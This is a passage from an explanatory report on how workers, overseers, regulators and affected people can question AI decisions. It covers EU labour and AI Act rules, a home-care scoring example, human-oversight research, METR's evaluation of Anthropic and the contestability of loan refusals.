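Each additional point of psychological safety was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI (odds ratio 1.30, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.49). At the firm's average, that would correspond to an increase in the share of users from about 56% to about 62%. A point is a large difference, since most employees scored within about 0.6 points of the average. The paper describes the scale as having seven points in one place and five in another, so it is unclear how much a point represents. Among people who already used AI, psychological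 safety had no significant association with how often they used it (a coefficient of 0.08 on a six-point scale) or for how long (0.01). The results did not differ significantly by seniority, experience or region.

The study is reasonable evidence that people who feel safe are somewhat more likely to try AI tools. It cannot show that feeling safe was the cause, because the employees answered all the questions in one survey. The researchers also did not account for how useful people thought the tools were.

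Adoption is a poor measure of people's willingness to challenge AI, and may even indicate the opposite. A consultant who uses a chatbot every hour and never checks its answers counts as an adopter, while one who refuses to use it because she has found serious errors does not. The caseworker does not have that choice, because the council requires her to use the tool. One statement in the questionnaire asks whether team members raise concerns about plans or decisions, but the researchers used it to measure psychological safety, not whether anyone had questioned an AI output.

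Reich and colleagues also cite a 2017 analysis of 117 studies that linked psychological safety to sharing information and learning at work. Those behaviours are closer to speaking up, but the evidence is still not specific to AI. A more direct study would give staff some AI outputs that the researchers knew to be wrong, then record who objected and what happened to them.

The last part matters because people can feel safe when they are not. A caseworker, for example, may feel safe only because she has never disagreed with her manager.

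### Information and experts for workers' representatives

A caseworker is less exposed if someone else can raise the problem for the whole team. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 7, employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. This duty will also apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

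This narrow duty requires employers to tell workers that they "will be subject to the use" of the system, but not to ask for their opinion. It may not cover the caseworker, because the tool assesses residents and she only operates it. She would have a stronger claim to be covered if managers also used the tool to track how often she departed from its scores and judged her performance on that basis. The Act leaves other duties to consult staff in place, as Recital 92 makes clear, and some national laws go much further.

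In Germany, employees of a private company can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with their employer. Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act allows the council to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when it needs one to do its job. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so employers can no longer argue that it does not need one. The two sides still have to agree on the expert, what she will examine and her fee. If they cannot, a labour court can decide.

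An expert is particularly useful to a German works council because an employer needs the council's consent, or a decision from a conciliation board, to introduce a system that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The expert can help the council decide what conditions to set. The home-care caseworkers could not rely on this law even in Germany, because they work for a public authority and separate laws govern staff representation in the public sector.

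### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most detailed rules on questioning AI at work are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. They cover people who get their work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and could also apply to home care. If an app assigned visits to the carers who wash and dress the residents, those carers could well have rights that the caseworker lacks.

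The directive addresses most of the conditions in the six-part test:

| Condition | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Information | By the first working day, a document in plain language about the automated systems in use, the main factors in their decisions and how much each factor counts |
| Competence | An expert of their own choice for workers' representatives, if they need one to examine a planned system |
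| Time and resources | Payment of the expert's reasonable costs by any platform with more than 250 workers in the country |
| Authority | A right to request a review, and a ban on closing or suspending an account without a human decision |
| Protection | A ban on dismissing or otherwise punishing people for using these rights |
| Duty to respond | A precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks of a request for review |

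Platforms must also name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss decisions with workers, a role somewhat like that of Herrmann's intermediary. If a platform closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Platforms must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to new automated systems or substantial changes to existing ones. At least every two years, they must evaluate the effects of automated decisions and involve the representatives in doing so. The staff who carry out this oversight must be able to override a decision, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so.

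Platforms often treat their workers as self-employed, and the directive makes it easier for those workers to claim employee status. Self-employed people also get most of the rights to information, explanation and review, although the right to a review excludes some who trade through a platform as businesses. Only representatives of people who count as employees are entitled to be consulted and to have the help of a paid expert.

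Another gap is that a worker gets no paid time to read the document or prepare a complaint. The platform reviews its own decision, though she can go to court if she disagrees, and a union can take part in the case. The court can order the platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. Consultation gives the representatives no veto, so it is still on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, although the employer has to reply. If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it. Read literally, this means that if a worker asks for a review on the tenth day, the deadline for correcting the decision will pass before the platform has to answer her.

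A directive takes effect mainly through national law, and until a state adopts such a law, workers there generally cannot enforce these rights against a private company. All but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few had laws that already met parts of the directive.

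In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them, but this is slow. Human Rights Watch suggests some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. New laws could also make workers worse off. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), fears that the Czech Republic could use the change to reduce protection for other employees. Under one clause, the directive is not a valid reason for lowering the protection platform workers already have, but the clause does not mention workers in other sectors.

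It is too early to know whether these rights work. The first national laws are new, and the Commission does not have to review the directive until December 2029.

### One doubtful score at two councils

Suppose two councils use the same home-care tool, and at each, a caseworker receives a score that would give a resident nine hours of care instead of the current fourteen. Each caseworker knows that the resident's daughter works full time and suspects that the tool's question about relatives is the reason for the lower figure.

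The first council has none of these arrangements. The caseworker reads in the manual that the company has "validated" the scores. She writes to the helpdesk and learns that the scoring method is confidential. The contract does not give the council access to the logs, so her manager cannot check either. She could depart from the score, but she would have to fill in another form, and she has three more visits to make that afternoon. A colleague who did this several times last year had an uncomfortable meeting about the budget. The caseworker signs for nine hours. Others in the office have similar doubts, but each thinks their own case is unusual.

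The second council negotiated a better contract and agreed some rules with its staff. In the instructions, the company warns that it has not tested the scores separately for residents whose relatives have jobs. The caseworker has one protected hour a week for doubtful cases, and uses it to look at the log with an analyst. They find that the answer about the daughter took off four hours. The caseworker may restore those hours while the council investigates, and under the rules her manager cannot count this against her. A named officer telephones the daughter, explains what happened and asks how much care she can really provide.

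The caseworker also reports the problem to the staff representatives, who find 30 similar files. Their expert, whom the council pays, confirms that the tool treats every nearby relative as an available carer. The council then uses its contract to demand that the company correct the tool within a month, and caseworkers ignore the question until it does.

The resident at the second council gets thirteen hours, but the outcome could have been different. If the expert had found that the question predicted the use of paid care quite accurately, only the political issue of whether families should have to provide care would have remained. The managers could also decide that they cannot afford the extra hours and lower everybody's allowance. The arrangements make faults much easier to find and harder to ignore, but the council still controls the budget.

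### Delay, cost and confidentiality

Employers can object that consultation delays useful systems, and a few weeks may matter if the old assessments are leaving residents without care. Under the EU's general rules on consulting employees, however, an employer can go ahead once it has listened and given a reasoned reply. The German consent requirement can cause longer delays because the works council can withhold its consent. Consultation can also save time later. The car manufacturer's operators knew which warnings led them to inspect healthy machines, and acting on that knowledge before the software was fully deployed would have avoided some wasted inspections.

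Cost is a stronger objection. One protected hour a week for each of forty caseworkers adds up to slightly more than a full-time post. The council would also have to pay for the analyst, the intermediary or the expert, and all this money could be spent on care instead. Herrmann accepts that closer integration of AI into an organisation takes more effort, and argues that it is most worthwhile for companies that want continuous improvement. He does not put a price on the effort or the benefits, so the council cannot use his study to determine whether a full-time post is worth it.

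EU lawmakers have partly accepted the cost argument. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council say the AI Act caused a heavier compliance burden than expected, which they attribute to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Those delays are more a reason to finish that work than to drop the duties. The lawmakers give no figures for the burden that the AI literacy duty placed on smaller firms. For platforms, employment lawyers interviewed for Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* expect problems with the rules on automated systems and possibly a wave of claims for employee status. Those claims could be expensive because of employment rights such as sick pay, not because of the duty to explain an algorithm.

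The car manufacturer's managers worried instead that staff would use their authority in their own interest. At the council, a caseworker might restore hours to avoid an argument with an angry family. The council could limit this by recording each departure from a score and having a team look for patterns. The team should also look for caseworkers who never depart from the score, since they may not be checking it.

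Suppliers and employers also worry about confidentiality. The company may have spent years on its scoring method, and the files contain details of residents' illnesses. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weak reasons to refuse an expert access. EU rules on consulting employees already allow an employer to share information in confidence, and require the representatives and their experts to keep it secret. They also let an employer withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, though a company could abuse this exception. For the question about relatives, the expert would need the answers, the scores and the weight of each question, but not the residents' names.

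## Overseers, auditors and regulators

However well a council treats its caseworkers, some of them will sign off on a score they should have questioned. The senior officer who reviews their decisions is supposed to catch these mistakes, and the regulator is supposed to notice if she doesn't. Lawmakers and companies often present human review as a main safeguard against faulty AI systems, so it matters a lot whether people can do it.

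### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She also needs self-control, so that she can choose an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests due weight. An overseer can lack any one of these and still have the other three.

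If she lacks causal power, she can read the resident's file, see that the daughter works full time and enter fourteen hours instead of nine, but her change has no effect. The software that plans the carers' visits takes its hours straight from the tool, so the carers still come for nine. Sterz and colleagues call an ineffective choice like this a pseudo-option. Another example is a stop button that doesn't work.

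If she lacks epistemic access, her entry does change the visits, but her screen shows only the score and the hours. She cannot know that an answer about the daughter lowered the score, so she has no reason to intervene. A list of the answers on the form and a note from the caseworker might be enough, even if she did not understand everything about the tool.

Self-control depends partly on attention. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. After reading thirty-eight sensible files in a row, the senior officer may no longer be taking in the thirty-ninth, even though it contains everything she needs.

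Finally, suppose the officer also manages the home-care budget. She is alert, sees the mistake and could correct it, but every hour of care she restores counts against her at the end of the year. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. They also warn that making overseers accountable can backfire. If the council demands a written report each time the officer departs from a score, she may accept a doubtful score because she is not sure she could defend changing it.

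These conditions overlap with the six-part test but add fitting intentions. The test assumes that a person wants to object, which is a safer assumption about the resident than about an official. However, Sterz and colleagues have no separate condition for protection from retaliation. Under their conditions, an officer who keeps quiet because she fears for her job would seem to have the wrong intentions, even though the fault lies mostly with her managers.

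Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, since the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. This makes their definition widely usable but hard to enforce. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that a regulator can observe procedure, such as whether an organisation assigned and trained an overseer. It is much harder to observe whether the overseer could and would overturn a bad output.

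### Overseeing one case and overseeing many

A single officer cannot do all the work of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for dividing it up, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines. They distinguish a task layer, in which people do a job with the AI system, from an oversight layer, in which people monitor that job and intervene when necessary. Each layer consists of a task, technology, people and an organisation, although the task layer may have no people in it if the system is fully automated, and overseers may work without special technology. One of their examples is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain:

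| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect acute bleeding on a CT scan of the head and make a diagnosis | Correct diagnostic errors and fix problems in the way staff interpret scans |
| Technology | An AI tool that highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of bleeding | Software that records diagnoses for audits or flags possible misdiagnoses |
| People | Radiologists or emergency doctors who interpret the scan and decide on treatment | A senior radiologist who audits decisions, and safety officers who watch for changes in the tool's performance |
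| Organisation | Clinical protocols, IT systems and rules for using the tool | Time for reviews, contact between front-line and senior radiologists, and a division of responsibilities |

Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In the hospital, the division looks roughly like this:

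| Oversight | Who does it | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports on the scan | One patient's scan and the tool's output | Ignore or correct the output and alert other doctors |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of disagreements and repeated incident reports | Restrict or suspend the tool, or require retraining |
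| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies | Compliance reports, notices of harm and negligence claims | Order retraining, impose sanctions or withdraw certification |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the tool starts to miss small bleeds on its images. A radiologist who notices a missed bleed corrects the report, and that patient gets the right treatment. But she cannot tell from one scan whether the tool has a general problem. The safety team can compare the tool's results with the radiologists' reports, find that most of the missed bleeds came from the new scanner, and stop using the tool with that scanner. If the supplier refuses to retrain the tool, a compliance officer or regulator may have to insist. This process works much better if the radiologist reports the tool's mistake as well as correcting it.

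The radiologist is both a user of the tool and its real-time overseer. Gaube and colleagues allow this because their framework describes roles, and one person can hold more than one. But this means treatment might start without anyone else looking at the scan.

Gaube and colleagues group what helps or hinders overseers into human, technical and organisational factors. Human factors include knowledge, skill and motivation. Technical factors include the tool's reliability, its warnings and how clearly it displays uncertainty. Organisational factors include time, resources and clear responsibilities. An expert radiologist with an excellent display may still miss a bleed if the hospital gives her too little time to read each scan.

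The home-care council has concentrated on real-time oversight, with an officer who reads one file at a time. But the question about relatives affects many files slightly, and each case looks plausible by itself, so the problem needs systemic oversight. An analyst with a year's records and the authority to suspend the question might help residents more than a second officer would.

The framework is mainly for planning. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and radiology. In the hiring case, it revealed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know in advance. The trials did not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

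### When review creates more errors than it removes

Overseers also make mistakes. In this invented example, several councils share a review office that receives 400 of the tool's scores a day, of which 12 (3%) are wrong and 388 are correct. A single reviewer has a little over a minute for each score. She catches half of the wrong scores but also overrides 2% of the correct ones. The last column of the table is for two reviewers, who each handle half the scores. With twice the time for each score, they are assumed to catch 75% of the wrong ones and override only 1% of the correct ones.

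| Per day | No review | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores caught | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong scores missed | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Errors added by wrong overrides | 0 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Errors left at the end | 12 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

The single reviewer introduces more errors than she fixes. She accepts 98% of the correct scores, but correct scores outnumber wrong ones 32 to 1, so the 2% she wrongly rejects add up. She would have to catch about 65% of the wrong scores to fix as many errors as she introduces.

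Whether a second reviewer is worth the money depends on how many errors the extra time removes. Suppose a reviewer costs €200 a day and an error costs €50 on average. The second reviewer must then remove at least four errors a day to cover her cost. The extra time could do this by raising the share of wrong scores caught from 50% to about 83%, or by cutting wrong overrides from 2% to about 1%. In the table both rates improve, and the second reviewer removes 6.9 errors, worth about €344.

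That looks worthwhile only because the single reviewer did so badly. Compared with no review, two reviewers remove 5.1 errors, worth about €256, and cost €400. They are worth having only if an average error costs more than about €78. Losing five hours of care a week surely costs more than that, though a council that counted only its own expenses might conclude otherwise.

The totals also weight all errors equally. If the reviewer's wrong overrides mostly give people slightly too much care, and the errors she catches would have left people with far too little, even the single reviewer may be doing more good than harm. The council would need to know the direction of the errors as well as their number.

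Reviewers can also do better by checking fewer scores. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the outputs most in need of review. Suppose it selects 100 scores that include 9 of the 12 wrong ones. At the same rates as before, a single reviewer leaves 9.3 errors, fewer than with no review, and has four times as long for each score. The benefit depends on which scores the software selects. If it doesn't select those of residents with working daughters, no one will review their files.

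### Experiments on human review

The error rates of real overseers are usually not known. Researchers studying why overseers miss errors have mostly looked at automation bias, the tendency to use a system's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Sterz and colleagues explain that this is most likely with reliable systems, because it makes sense to pay attention to something else when a tool is nearly always right. People can also become careless after a long time without bad consequences.

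Two studies of doctors from 2023 are typical of the earlier evidence. In one, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were. In the other, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of their errors, it does not mean they would have done better overall without the AI.

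The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined bias against groups of people in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, from Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased with the fair system but still reflected their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power to reject the advice, but their intentions were not suited to preventing discrimination.

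*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which also gives little reason for confidence. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them led to losses on decisions but gains on tasks that involved creating something. It also led to losses where the AI alone outperformed people, and gains where the AI did not.

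This is a demanding comparison, because a person and an AI system together can do worse than the better of the two and still beat the other. But it fits the review office's numbers. If the company improved the tool so that only 1% of its scores were wrong, it would produce four wrong scores a day. The same reviewer would catch two and add about eight errors of her own. As AI systems improve, a person who checks every output needs to be much more accurate to be useful.

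Sterz and colleagues cite more encouraging results, including cases in which people did recognise a system's errors. They also describe a method in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from all the answers. Another idea is for reviewers to form their own view before seeing the system's output, so that it is less likely to influence them.

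Human review is therefore most justified where people know something the system doesn't. The caseworker has visited the resident at home and heard about the daughter's job. The senior officer has only the file, so unless the caseworker wrote this down, the officer is less able to correct the score than the caseworker she supervises.

### Legitimising faulty systems and blaming overseers

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone means well. According to Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents in 2022. Wilson and colleagues quote his conclusion that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Because officials believe a person will catch the errors, they adopt systems they would otherwise reject, and if a system causes harm, they can say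 that a person made the final decision. In Green's view, these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

The home-care council could follow this path. A councillor asks whether the tool is safe, and the director replies that a senior officer reviews its scores. Satisfied, the councillor votes for the purchase. Nobody mentions that the officer has forty files a day to review, or asks how many wrong scores she has caught.

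The EDPS gives a British example of oversight without authority. In 2020 the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, whose members may have understood the problem but lacked the causal power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Overseers in this position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite her work when they warn that organisations can make scapegoats of individual overseers.

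If the resident falls during one of her missing hours, the council may discipline the senior officer who signed the decision. The managers who set the number of files and the company that wrote the question about relatives would escape attention. Sterz and colleagues help to explain why this is unfair. They treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility as well as for effective oversight. On their account, an officer who could not have known that the score was wrong was not responsible for failing to correct it. They caution that the law may define responsibility differently, so this argument might not help the officer at a disciplinary hearing.

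Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. One can use their conditions for effective oversight to check whether a particular overseer meets them and what would have to change. Similarly, the EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should presume that the system decides automatically and build in effective oversight.

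This is a good reply to anyone who thinks oversight can never work, but Green's position is more moderate. He wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. A list of conditions is not evidence that an agency has met them, and a council could claim to meet all four after a short training course. The two positions are compatible if the council has to prove its claim. It could, for example, mix some files with known errors into the officer's queue and record how many she finds. If she finds two out of ten, the director should not describe her as a safeguard.

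### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act divides the work of making oversight effective between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues quote the abilities that paragraph 4 says overseers should have, as far as appropriate and proportionate. The matching in this table is largely theirs:

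| What overseers must be able to do | Condition it supports |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Causal power and self-control |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control |

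Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matters because a council officer can use the developer's override button only if the council allows it. Bauer adds that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an organisation cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

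The two articles cover power and knowledge much better than motives. Sterz and colleagues find almost nothing in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, although its penalties give organisations a reason to comply. An officer with a budget to protect could therefore have all the training and authority the Act requires and still have a strong reason to leave low scores alone. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the output but not the input. In the home-care case the problem is in the input, so the officer needs to see the answer about the daughter.

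Another weakness is that the articles do not limit how many decisions an overseer may review in a given time, or set a share of errors that overseers must catch. The forty files would therefore be unlawful only if a court or regulator found that the workload made oversight ineffective or that the council had failed to provide the necessary support. Sterz and colleagues expect technical standards to settle some of these questions, but a court may still decide that following a standard was not enough. Until these postponed duties apply, the council's own rules and its contract with the company matter more.

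### What supervisory bodies need

A regulator can examine the whole arrangement, including the officer's workload, if it has access, expertise, independence and the power to impose sanctions. Without access to the records, it has to rely on what the council says. It also needs staff who can work out from those records that the question about relatives is causing the problem. If it depends on the council for money or future work, it may avoid looking closely. Without sanctions, it can only ask the council to change. Even the power to fine may not be enough. European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI but failed to collect the money.

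The AI Act gives regulators access to AI systems in stages. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce most of the Act in each country, start with the developer's documentation and data, and can test or audit the system. Under *Article 74*, they can see a high-risk system's source code only if they give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted the other methods or found them insufficient. These limits are unlikely to matter much for the home-care tool, since a regulator could find the fault by changing the answer about relatives on a few forms and comparing the scores.

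Other public bodies may understand the harm better than a market surveillance authority. *Article 77* of the EU AI Act gives a role to those that protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. These bodies differ from country to country. Digital Austria's government page *Artificial Intelligence* lists child protection, employee protection, ombudsman offices and human rights institutions among the fields involved.

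Since the 2026 amendment to Article 77, these bodies request information from the market surveillance authority, which must give them access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the developer or deployer without undue delay. The original article let them request documentation on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and benefits, and required them to inform that authority. The amendment widens the scope from documentation to "any information or documentation" and drops the reference to particular categories of system. These bodies can still request only what they need to do their jobs, and only information that organisations or authorities created or maintained under the Act.

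An equality body that suspects the home-care tool of disadvantaging daughters may benefit from the amendment. It no longer has to argue with the software company, and the market surveillance authority probably has more technical staff. But the body now depends on how quickly and willingly that authority acts, and "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. The amendment leaves the body's other powers intact, so if it can demand documents from a council under national law, it can still do so. It may need to, because the Act's documentation duties do not yet apply to tools like this one.

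If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, Article 77 also lets the body ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. This gives the body expertise that a small ombudsman's office could not afford. The body must keep what it learns confidential, so the resident may hear that the tool treated her unfairly without seeing the evidence.

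Private auditors have fewer powers. An auditor hired by the software company sees only what the company lets her see, and may want its business again. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register on which AI auditors would have to enrol and through which people could report misconduct. The register would make it easier to find an auditor and learn about complaints against her, but it would not by itself give her more access or change who pays her.

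Outside experts can also lose their independence through the terms of access. The EDPS recounts that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm but was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Experts who sign such an agreement may be unable to tell students about the flaws they find, while those who refuse remain free to speak but know less about the algorithm.

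### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave an outside evaluator unusually deep access on terms that raised the same difficulty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic supplied internal data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and METR interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

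METR published its conclusions on 5 November, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential details that might help rival companies move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

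Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The safety reason is plausible, because if a few techniques explain most of the speed-up, publishing them could help every competitor. But Anthropic would also want to keep them secret for profit, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered in any particular redaction. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Infobae says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than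 is ideal.

METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), prepared with access to a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report understated how much development was accelerating, a comparison it could not have made from the public report alone.

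METR is only partly independent of the AI companies it evaluates. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. The companies also choose who evaluates them, which worries some experts, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator that embarrassed one company too often might get no invitations from others.

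Anthropic announced a separate arrangement in mid-October, while this assessment was under way. CNA reports that six METR employees now have office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators get less, and those at the lowest of three levels carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at that level.

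Even at the highest level, METR cannot impose sanctions. It can tell the public that a company has understated a risk, and investors, customers or lawmakers may then react. A regulator could do more with the same evidence if it received the unredacted version under a duty of confidentiality, like the one that applies to bodies using Article 77. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors would then be a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence, provided the regulator could keep it secure and had staff who understood it.

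## What an affected person needs to know to contest a decision

METR could read internal data and question staff before it judged Anthropic's progress, but someone who wants to challenge a decision about herself usually has only a letter. In an invented example, a bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans refuses to lend a woman €10,000 for a car. The bank writes that it would have accepted her if she earned €3,000 more a year.

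This is advice on recourse. She can work overtime, apply again and probably get the loan, but she still doesn't know whether the refusal was a mistake. Perhaps the bank's file gives her income as €27,000 when she earns €31,000. She would then already earn the extra €3,000, but she can't tell because the bank didn't say what income figure it used. If she follows the advice, she may spend a year working overtime to make up for a typing error.

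*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial, because a bank may prefer that nobody finds its error. A loan applicant also needs different information for each. Recourse depends on things she can change, such as her income, while the best evidence for contesting a decision often concerns things she can't, such as her age or ethnicity.

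### What makes a decision wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives a formal account of when a decision is open to challenge. Suppose a bank is considering a loan application, and let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Ideally, the bank would lend whenever *y* is 1, but nobody can observe *y* in advance. The bank therefore uses her features *x*, such as income and debts, and chooses a threshold *τ* for the probability of repayment. If *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with her features repays, the correct decision on this evidence is to lend when *p(x)* > *τ*. The bank doesn't know *p(x)* either, so it lends when a model's estimate of that probability, based on a file that may contain mistakes, is above *τ*.

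Suppose the bank requires an estimated 80% chance of repayment. The model estimates 77% for the applicant, but 84% of people with her true features repay. The refusal is "epistemically contestable" because the bank has misjudged what the evidence supports. It is "normatively contestable" if she would have repaid. A refusal can be one without the other. If she is among the 16% who would default, the bank was right only by luck, and the refusal is epistemically but not normatively contestable.

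The account holds the bank to its own standards. Most disputes end in negotiation and not in court, and a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay can hardly ignore good evidence that she is one of them. The drawback is that she cannot use this account to dispute the threshold or the bank's aims. It gives her three grounds for reversing the decision:

| Ground | What she has to show | How to check it |
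|---|---|---|
| Incorrect feature values | The file is wrong, and the model would accept her true details | Run the model again with the corrected details |
| Predictive multiplicity | Equally good models reach different decisions about her | Train more models by the same process and count their decisions |
| Overruling evidence | A fact that the model does not consider would change the decision | There is no general method, so she has to persuade the bank |

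To contest a decision based on incorrect values, an applicant needs a copy of her data and "what-if access", the ability to try other inputs in the model. If she proves that she earns €31,000 and the model accepts her at that income, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model.

Overruling evidence might be a signed contract for a better job that starts next month. The paper offers a proof that, with ideal models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, though strictly this holds only for a threshold of 50%. A bank with a threshold of 80% in effect treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a wrongly refused one. For that bank, more evidence cannot increase the expected cost of its errors, but it can increase their number. Either way, the bank has a good reason to read the contract, but it has to guess how much the contract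 matters because its model has never used such information.

### When equally good models disagree

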